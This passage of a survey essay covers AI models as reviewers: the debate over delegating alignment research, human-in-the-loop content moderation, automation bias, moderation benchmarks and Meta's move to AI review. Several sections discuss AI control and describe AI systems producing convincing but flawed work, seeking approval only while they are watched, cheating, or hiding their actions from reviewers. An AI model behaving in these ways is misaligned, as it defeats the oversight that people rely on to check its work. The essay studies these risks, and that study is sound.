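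Wentworth therefore disagrees with the principle that checking is easier than producing. Leike's examples of it included people who can compare smartphones they couldn't build. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) gives the objects in his house as counterexamples. He expects that if he researched almost any of them, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He hadn't known to look for these flaws, so manufacturers had no reason to fix them. Wentworth understands the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to think that checking is generally easy, and he attributes most of their disagreement about AI to this point.

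Computer science supports Leike's argument less than it may appear to. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that computer scientists define NP, the usual example, as the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

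However, a reviewer can reject any program it can't understand and ask for a simpler one. A flawed refrigerator is also consistent with Leike's claim, which was only that checking is easier than producing. A critic of Wentworth's 2023 article argues in a review posted under it that if people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't thought of, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. The critic doubts that the world is like that, but still thinks delegation would need great caution and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

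In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) predicts that a laboratory will ask an early AI how to make a much stronger one safe and receive "slop", meaning work that looks fine but is wrong. He considers this a more likely cause of failure than deceit. The laboratory can't test the answer without building the dangerous system. If it asks the AI to criticise its own proposal, Wentworth expects arguments that satisfy the researchers but contain subtle, fatal gaps, because it is easier to find an argument that sounds good to a particular group of people than to solve the problem.

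In a comment listed in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky imagines that in 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to tell it honestly whether its forecast of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. In his example, the funder's judges always preferred essays that reassured them. An AI trained on their preferences would learn to be reassuring, and Yudkowsky asks how it could ever learn to tell them they were wrong. *AGI Ruin* claims more generally that if people can fully understand what a plan will do, the AI that produced it is not powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI.

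Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, replies that judges can reward good reasoning without knowing the right conclusion. They would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. To limit bias, they would use questions they had no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Developers would then test the agents, for example by withholding everything written after 2020 and checking whether they forecast events better than people and rediscovered the main findings of the following years. The agents would only need to reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them.

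Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that difficulties with evaluation also hold back the automation of other sciences and of work on more capable AI, because this gives companies strong commercial reasons to overcome them. But he acknowledges that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions could arrive too late, after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly.

Wentworth doesn't expect delegation to work in most cases, though he still gives it a significant chance of success. Clymer concedes that his method fails if the agents are seriously misaligned from the start. An agent that sought human approval would appear to seek the truth while that earned approval, but might stop once people could no longer evaluate its work. Developers would have to rule this out before relying on the agents, so people would need to solve part of the alignment problem before delegating the rest.

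## The case for limited use, with people making the decisions

People who hold the third position accept many of the critics' complaints about reviewer models but would still use the models for jobs where their faults do limited damage, such as choosing what a moderator should read first. On this view, an operator should measure a model's error rates on the material it will review, choose a use where those rates are acceptable, and keep measuring. People write the policy, decide the doubtful and serious cases, and check only samples of the rest.

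### Dividing the work

Suppose a user reports a comment, and a model estimates how likely it is to break the policy. The system drops the report if the estimate is very low and automatically removes the comment if it is very high. A moderator reads the comments in between, perhaps with the suspicious words highlighted. The model also rates comments that moderators have already decided on, without being given their decisions, and a second moderator reviews those where the model and the first moderator disagree. If a comment's author appeals, a person reviews the appeal.

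*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes five such uses of a model, which it calls design patterns. The Google team tried out one of them, rater assistance, on live work and simulated the other four on 50,000 English comments that Google's moderators had already rated. The ranges below cover policies on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation.

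| Pattern | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Drops items that look harmless | Dropped 54.5–98.2% of harmless comments while passing on 99% of violations |
| Rapid escalation | Acts at once on items that look clearly harmful | Caught 48.8–99.7% of violations at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every item | Agreed with moderators on 90.1–98.2% of comments |
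| Human rater validation | Rates the same items separately, so that more people can settle disagreements | Disagreed with moderators on 7.4% of comments |
| Human rater assistance | Highlights words that may break the policy | Raised moderators' precision by 11 points and recall by 9 |

These percentages are out of date because the model was PaLM 2, which is now old. They also come from simulated queues in which half the comments broke the policy. If only one comment in ten were a violation, the setting that caught 48.8% of harassment with 95% precision would fall to about 69% precision, so nearly a third of the automatic removals would be mistakes.

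Moderators rejected about 90% of the user reports in Google's live queue. In a pilot, the model rated 2,700 reported items without affecting what happened to them. Thomas and colleagues estimated that pre-filtering could have cut the moderators' reading by 41.5% while passing on 95.1% of violations. If about 270 of the items were violations, pre-filtering would have removed about 13 of them. Tonneau and colleagues have since simulated triage for hate speech on Twitter, where violations are much rarer.

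Disagreements between the model and the moderators were a good place to look for human error. The researchers reread 400 of them and sided with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy. When they rechecked 500 of the original labels, they disputed at most 8% in any category. An auditor with limited time would therefore find far more mistakes by reading disagreements than by reading decisions at random. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions, since the researchers weren't trained moderators and couldn't see the surrounding conversation.

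The trial of highlighting is weaker evidence. Moderators who had volunteered for it rated more than 500 items with highlights, and the researchers compared these ratings with the same people's work in the previous two weeks. No group worked without highlights during the trial, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

### When an item is worth a person's time

An operator who divides the work this way has to decide how suspicious an item must be before a person reads it. Let p be the probability that the item is harmful, C_miss the cost of missing a harmful item, and C_false the cost of a false alarm, which here is mostly a moderator's wasted time. Leaving the item unread has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Sending it to a person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Sending it is the cheaper choice when

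p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a post is worth reading when its chance of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier example of a million posts, 5.1% of the flagged posts were harmful, so they are barely worth reading. Only about 0.03% of the unflagged posts were harmful, so they would be worth reading only if a miss were over 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A company might well judge a miss to be that much worse if it were checking for an agent sabotaging its servers.

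Automatic removal needs a much higher threshold because it saves one review but risks deleting a harmless post. If a wrongful deletion is 50 times as bad as having to do a review, removing a post without review makes sense only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 50, so p must exceed 98%. People should therefore review posts with p between 4.8% and 98%.

The calculation works only if the model's probabilities are realistic. A model adjusted on a test set in which half the items are harmful will overestimate the probability of harm on real traffic. When such a model rates a post at 50%, the post's content is no evidence either way, so at a base rate of 0.3% the real probability that the post is harmful is still 0.3%. The post would need a rating of about 94% to reach the 4.8% threshold.

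The formula also leaves the hardest choice, where to set the threshold, to people. Two operators with the same model and error rates could reasonably set different thresholds if one cares more about missed threats and the other about silenced users.

### Counting harm with an unreliable detector

Some safety questions are about totals, such as whether hate speech increased after an election or how often a company's agents cheat. A model can help answer these even if its individual judgements are too unreliable to act on, as long as the operator knows its error rates.

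The flagged rate is the share of all items that the model flags. It is made up of correct flags, which are recall × true rate, and false alarms, which are false-positive rate × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1),

where specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

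Suppose a model flags 6% of a million posts as harmful, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The true rate of harmful posts is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3%. That is roughly 13,300 posts, and the model flagged about 10,700 of them. The other 49,300 flags are false alarms. The estimated total is right even though more than four in five flags are wrong.

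The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. It doubles to 2.6% if that rate is really 4%, and falls to zero if it is 6%, because false alarms alone would then explain every flag. An operator who measured a false-positive rate of 5% on 1,000 harmless posts could be fairly confident only that it was between about 3.6% and 6.4%, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 3.1%. Testing on 10,000 harmless posts would narrow the estimate to between 0.8% and 1.9%, not counting any error in the measured recall.

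Changes over time are easier to estimate. If the flagged rate rises from 6% to 7.5%, the true rate has risen by about two percentage points, whether the false-positive rate is 4% or 5%. This assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, but they may change if users invent new slang or agents find new ways to cheat. People therefore need to keep labelling fresh random samples.

### What European law requires

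European law gives this position some support. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users challenge moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a post up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. The rule covers only complaints, so a platform may still automate its first decision.

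Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to read every complaint. Recital 58, an explanatory passage, calls for human review of complaint-handling systems, and they take this to mean review of the system as a whole. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and Griffin and Stallman expect that moderators with too many complaints would just approve the software's decisions. They would prefer a smaller number of well-paid experts to study representative samples and correct the system's faults, though they think people who lose a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a person. Their reading fits the case for limited use well, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at a particular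 user's wrongly deleted post.

*ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* (Vargas Penagos, 2024) explains that Article 15(1)(e) of the same law also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. Limited use depends on this information.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

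The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Annex III doesn't list content moderation or the reading of agents' transcripts, so Article 14 isn't a legal duty for most of the work discussed here, though it is a model of good oversight.

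### Whether people really check

The main objection to limited use is that the person who is supposed to decide may just approve whatever the machine suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how automation bias has led people in settings such as aviation to overlook problems that the system didn't flag and to act on its wrong advice. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

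In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues found that the interface made a large difference. They asked people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

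When the AI's help was misleading, 46.0% of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of those who saw arguments on both sides. The most damaging errors were near misses, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. When the help was correct, people who saw a single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. If these four figures are accurate, a single suggestion produces better decisions only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People who saw a single suggestion were also faster, with a median time of 204 seconds against 236.

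People also catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but when spotting an error required understanding the rules for which figures counted, they caught only 31%. Deference to the AI can't fully explain this, because only 21% of participants accepted the AI's figure in one difficult case where it was correct. The task itself was probably too hard for many of them. Most moderation decisions also depend on understanding rules.

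The same experiment casts doubt on some obvious remedies. Half the participants were given three wrong AI answers at the start, which should have warned them, but they were no better than the others at catching later errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants didn't help either, though it was only £0.75. Asking people to correct each figure they rejected made them reject fewer. People who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act pays too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias, and these results suggest that making overseers aware of the bias won't be enough.

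Even accurate information about a model's workings can make people trust it too much. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the AI's advice more often, although the advice was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing the conclusions conflict didn't change what people decided.

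Being more suspicious of AI is only a partial solution. If an AI is right three times in four, a person who overrides it at random will reject three correct answers for every wrong one. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person to a good model can therefore make decisions worse, and so can adding a poor model to a good moderator.

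These experiments may overstate the problem for professionals, since their participants were mostly ordinary people doing an unfamiliar task online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and three studies with similar participants and tasks found only weak signs of bias. Google's moderators, who were also doing their normal job, became more accurate with highlights, although Thomas and colleagues warned that such help could bias people towards agreeing with the model. But many moderators have strict quotas and little time for each post, which makes careful checking harder.

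An operator can reduce the bias by having moderators record their own verdict before they see the model's, as in Google's validation pattern. This takes moderators more time, so it suits audits and serious cases better than a queue of thousands. The operator could also add some deliberately wrong suggestions to the queue to measure how often moderators catch them. The error rate that matters for limited use is the combined rate of the person and the model, which the operator can't measure by testing the model alone.

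### Six questions of fact

The three positions differ partly over values, such as how bad it is to delete a harmless post. They also make different predictions about what models can do, and six questions would do most to settle those differences:

1. Can models identify harmful content in real traffic? The answer determines whether platforms can let them remove posts or only sort posts for moderators.
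2. Can models tell true claims from false ones? A moderator can often recognise abuse at a glance, but may need an hour to check a factual verdict, so leaving the decision to people saves less work here.
3. Do model critiques help people judge work they cannot check alone? Leike's plan depends on it, and Wentworth doubts it.
4. Can models review the records of other AI systems? An agent may have tried to hide what it did.
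5. Does a model's stated reasoning make its verdicts more trustworthy? Written reasons could help a person catch a mistake, or could make the mistake more persuasive.
6. Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes? It can't if both fail on the same items.

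## Whether models can identify harmful content in real traffic

Current models find many of the harmful posts in real traffic, but a large share of the posts they flag are harmless. A platform that let models delete posts without human review would remove a lot of legitimate speech. Scoring posts so moderators know which to read first is easier, and even older software does it fairly well. The best evidence comes from random samples of posts from Twitter and Bluesky.

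### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets, covering the eight languages and four English-speaking countries, from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. The 0.29% that were hateful amounts to about 225,000 tweets a day in the eight languages. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

Twitter's existing moderation did little about hateful tweets. Five months later, 20.4% of them had gone, including some that users had probably deleted themselves. After allowing for other differences between tweets, hateful tweets were not detectably more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points. Tweets that called for violence against a group survived about as often as other hateful tweets. A detector could therefore make many mistakes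 and still improve on Twitter's moderation.

The researchers tested popular open-source classifiers, Perspective API (a widely used service that scores text for toxicity) and GPT-5.1. None of them combined high precision with high recall in any language. Raising a classifier's threshold enough to avoid most false alarms made it miss most of the hate speech. GPT-5.1 had high recall but very low precision.

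Many of the false alarms looked like hate. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest, 38% on average were merely offensive, meaning they contained insults or swearing but didn't attack a protected group. Other false alarms quoted hateful language without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling. Merely offensive tweets are far more common on a real platform than in most test sets, which helps explain why detectors do better on test sets.

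The result for GPT-5.1 may understate what the model can do. Its prompt was short and defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group", but the annotators were looking for incitement and direct attacks. A model that followed this prompt would flag some tweets that the annotators correctly labelled as not hateful.

### Choosing what moderators read

The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, moderators who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450, or one in every 22 they read, compared with one in every 345 if they read tweets at random. This result comes from older classifiers, mostly Perspective API, because GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers. It supports using software for triage, but doesn't show that language models rank tweets any better.

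Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and people decide. They ranked each tweet by

predicted hatefulness × log(1 + e),

where e is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. A tweet that nobody has reacted to gets a score of zero, however hateful it is. The aim was to reduce people's exposure to hate, and two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no early reaction at all. The most popular 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the reactions.

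In the simulation, three moderators read each selected tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. The number of moderators came from a report the company filed in 2023, and the researchers assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech. With that many staff, the system prevented 24.5% of reactions to hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages for which the company had reported its staffing.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets would take about 21,700 moderators across all eight languages. Their wages would be roughly $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Having one moderator read each tweet instead of three would cut that to 2.6% of revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6% of revenue with three moderators per tweet.

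The researchers compared these costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. The same reduction in German would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. They conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits, but their estimates leave out management, training and office costs.

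The simulation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that moderators always recognise hate and remove it before it spreads. It also uses reactions in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, but a platform cannot prevent reactions it has already counted. The estimate is realistic only if the tweets that attract early attention also attract most of the later attention.

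Results varied widely between languages, partly because of the software and partly because of staffing. Average precision, the measure of each classifier's ranking, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the base rate for a random one. The best classifier scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. The software ranked Spanish tweets better than English or German ones, with a score of 0.28, but the simulated system prevented almost no exposure in Spanish because there were too few moderators for the number of tweets. Arabic had both a low score and too few moderators, and would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to achieve a similar reduction in exposure.

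### Newer models on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which could read images as well as text, on posts from Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements.

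The table gives F1 scores for the three sets that contained violations. The last column gives the calculated score for a program that flags every post.

| Set | Share judged unsafe | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Bluesky's own system | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Already moderated | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.51 |

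On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations (its recall), and 55% of its flags were correct (its precision). Bluesky's system found only 12% of the violations, but all of its flags were correct. GPT-5.6 found 58% of the violations, and 31% of its flags were correct.

These scores rest on only about 27 violations, or 2.7% of 1,000 posts. Gemini caught about 18 of them, so its true recall could plausibly be between 48% and 81%. It caught only two or three more than GPT-5.6. The difference in false alarms is clearer, at about 15 for Gemini and 35 for GPT-5.6.

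The models score far higher on the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, but an F1 score of 0.92 means little there. Most of those posts were violations, so Bluesky's system scored 0.91 by flagging every post in the set. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts.

The different base rates explain about two-thirds of the gap between the F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.92. If Gemini kept its error rates from the random posts but 83.7% of posts were unsafe, its F1 score would rise to about 0.80. The rest arises because the violations in the moderated set were easier to recognise, and Gemini caught 97% of them. Conversely, if violations were as rare as hate speech was on Twitter, the same error rates would reduce Gemini's precision from 55% to about 11%. Its precision on hate speech alone could be lower still, since Bluesky's categories include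 pornography and graphic images, which are probably easier to identify.

The posts that resembled moderated ones are a better test of whether a model can tell violations from harmless posts. Bluesky had left all of them unlabelled, though the researchers judged about a third to be unsafe. Gemini found 87% of those, and 80% of its flags were correct. A model this accurate could help a platform find violations its current system misses. Neither Gemini nor GPT-5.6 flagged any of the posts from verified organisations, though few of those were likely to be hard to judge.

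ModerationBench is a limited guide to real moderation. No professional moderators checked its labels, the models saw each post without the conversation around it, and the benchmark did not include video.

Having a leading model read every post would also be expensive. Running Gemini 3.5 with the full policy on all 4,000 posts cost about $49, or just over a cent per post. Twitter users posted roughly 98 million original tweets a day in the eight languages that Tonneau and colleagues studied. At that price, reading them all would cost about $440 million a year, slightly more than the wages of the moderators in the simulation. Tweets without images would be cheaper to process, but a platform would still save a lot by having a small classifier choose which posts the larger model reads.

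### What the policy text adds

One argument for relying on models is that they can apply a policy they have just been given. Majumdar and colleagues tested this by varying how much of Bluesky's policy was in the prompt. The shortest version, at 242 words, only described each label. The longest, at about 3,000 words, added the principles behind the policy and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software applies several of the labels automatically.

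With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores on the random posts by up to 25%. The models evidently used the rules, which made them less likely to flag harmless posts. This is another reason to think GPT-5.1 might have done better on Twitter with a fuller policy. However, Meta's policy is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, and the study didn't test whether models can apply a policy that long.

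Past decisions can replace the detailed rules. Given the label descriptions and ten typical examples of each label, Gemini scored 0.59 on the random posts, almost the same as with the full policy. But the examples included images, which made each verdict nearly three times as expensive.

Models built specifically for safety did worse than general-purpose ones. Meta trained Llama Guard 4, a version of its general-purpose model Llama 4, to recognise unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe answers from them. Using its own list of harms, Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which were harmless. With Bluesky's policy, it scored 0.24 and Llama 4 scored 0.44. Training on a fixed list of harms seems to have made the model less able to follow a different one.

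Shieldstral, a safety model designed to accept different policies, caught nearly all of the violations in the random sample, but it flagged 34% of the posts when only 2.7% were unsafe. A platform shouldn't assume that a safety model will suit social media, although these results don't show that either model is bad at checking chatbot conversations.

### Where the errors fall

A more detailed policy can't help if the answer depends on something that isn't in the post, such as who wrote it. For example, members of a group may use a reclaimed slur, a word once used to insult them, among themselves with pride or affection. The same sentence may be abusive if someone else writes it.

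*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 English posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. The systems included general models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and moderation tools such as Llama Guard 3.

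The systems' agreement with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system scored below zero. WildGuard, one of the moderation tools, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems beat that, both with definitions added to the prompt.

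The definitions helped some models and made others, including Llama 3, less accurate. Google's ShieldGemma improved from an F1 score of 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers told it that reclaimed language was not a violation. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory uses, so it would probably let more real abuse through.

The audit supports the critics' claim that a tolerable average can hide serious errors against one group, in this case Black users. But the models it tested are old, and newer ones may do better. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the community members had to assume that the author belonged to their group and the basic prompt didn't tell the models this. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to missing information rather than misreading. A platform could supply the author's profile, as in the sample prompt from Meta described earlier, but the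 model would have to guess the author's race or sexuality from it.

Posts can also be difficult to judge because moderators disagree about them. Kumar and colleagues' *Watch Your Language*, first released in 2023, found that models given a Reddit community's rules could detect violations with high accuracy. Alipour and colleagues later tested six models on 24,000 comments from Reddit's moderation logs, half of them from cases where moderators had made conflicting decisions. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and had to decide whether to approve or remove the comment.

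The measure was macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.50. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed with one another.

Even 0.61 is low, but the comment alone didn't always contain the reason for the moderator's decision. Almost 40% of the comments in the full logs were there because moderators had acted on a whole thread. A better model might score higher on undisputed cases. It would have less room to improve on disputed ones, because the study counted the last moderator's decision as correct even though another moderator had decided the opposite.

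Similarly, when one model labelled a Bluesky post as rude and another considered it harmless, two of the researchers independently judged which label was better, and they agreed in only 40% of cases. An operator could pay a person to review such posts. That person would have the authority to decide, but their answer would not be more accurate.

The Reddit logs also contain many disputes that a language model might prevent. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot had acted first and a person last, and the person was usually restoring a comment that the bot had removed. Many of these bots are simple keyword filters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on a list for detecting a banned topic. On cases involving bots, the best model scored 0.59, nearly as high as its score on undisputed cases. Replacing crude filters with language models could prevent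 some wrongful removals, even if the models can't settle arguments between moderators.

### Meta moves review to language models

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside companies that supply moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models. Meta planned to introduce each system over the next few years, once it consistently did better than existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. Meta said that in an early test the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

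*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a company statement, reported by Axios, that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Meta wanted language models to handle more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year. The target was a share of the work, not of the staff as Hutchinson's headline says.

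Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). The cuts included people who worked on user safety, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by the advocacy group APC that warns of the consequences for countries where Meta's past failures have contributed to violence.

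In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that they should leave up. Users also find it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

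Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more actual violations.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Suppose moderators make 1,000 mistakes in a test, 800 on English posts and 200 on Arabic ones, and the AI makes 570 and 300. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on Arabic posts. The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but takes 50% more decisions, it will make about 30% more mistakes. Staff who deal with complaints would notice either increase.

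The employees' account has weaknesses too. They gave no error rates, they presumably see mainly the cases that go wrong, and some of them may fear for their jobs. The staff cuts could also explain part of what they describe. A team that had lost half its people would struggle to help users whose posts were wrongly removed, even if a human moderator had made the mistake.

In its statement, Meta doesn't give the error rates behind the comparison. If moderators were wrong in 10% of their removals, a 13% improvement would leave the AI wrong in 8.7%. Meta also doesn't say whether the mistakes include violations that the AI missed, who decided which verdicts were correct, or which moderators the AI was compared with. The choice of moderators matters because, in OpenAI's 2023 comparison, experienced moderators outperformed GPT-4 but lightly trained ones did not. Nor does Meta give separate results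 for each language or kind of harm. In March, it reported that mistakes about sexual solicitation fell by more than 60%. If the tests are comparable, an average improvement of 13% means that the systems improved much less on some other harms, or got worse.

Meta's regular reports don't fill these gaps. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because this is a share of the hundreds of billions of items posted, it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. If people posted 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million of them. If it removed 400 million items in total, almost half of those removals could have been wrong.

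Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks its rules, from labelled samples. These estimates are sensitive to how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, the figure for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The company now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that measures violations misses the same posts as the AI that removes them, those posts will stay online and the reported prevalence will be too low.

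## Whether models can tell true claims from false ones

Language models are fairly good at recognising a false claim that somebody has already debunked, but much less reliable on a new one. When a fact-check is online, a model mostly has to find it and report the verdict. In the hours after an attack or an accident, no fact-check exists yet, and models have wrongly confirmed fake pictures and mislabelled videos. False posts also tend to spread fastest in those hours, when a platform most needs help identifying them.

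### How automated fact-checking works

Most systems follow roughly the same five steps. Suppose someone posts this about an invented town:

"Eastmere council closed the Mill Lane library in March. It spent £2 million on new offices the same month. Nobody on that council has ever read a book."

1. **Split the text into single claims.** The model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, replacing "it" with "Eastmere council". The post's real accusation, that the council gave up a library to pay for offices, isn't in any of the three sentences. Each could be true while the post as a whole misleads people.
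2. **Decide which claims need checking.** The first two do, but the third is a joke. A model that takes it literally will produce a pointless correction.
3. **Search for evidence.** The model writes queries and reads the results. It may find only an article about an earlier closure, or several websites that copied the post and look like independent confirmation.
4. **Compare each claim with the evidence.** Suppose the council's minutes say that the library closed in March for roof repairs and will reopen in June, and that councillors approved £2 million for offices over four years. A careless reader would notice "March", "£2 million" and "offices" and accept both claims.
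5. **Give a verdict.** The second claim is wrong, because the council approved the money but didn't spend it that month. The first is accurate but omits the reopening, and fact-checkers could reasonably disagree about whether to call it "mostly true" or "half true". If the minutes weren't online, the model should say that it can't tell, but it may guess.

Mistakes add up when a procedure has several steps. If each of five steps went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure would go right only 77% of the time.

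In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, a well-known early system for checking long answers from language models. It splits an answer into single facts and runs Google searches on each one. According to VentureBeat, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right 76 times. It also cost about a twentieth as much as human annotation.

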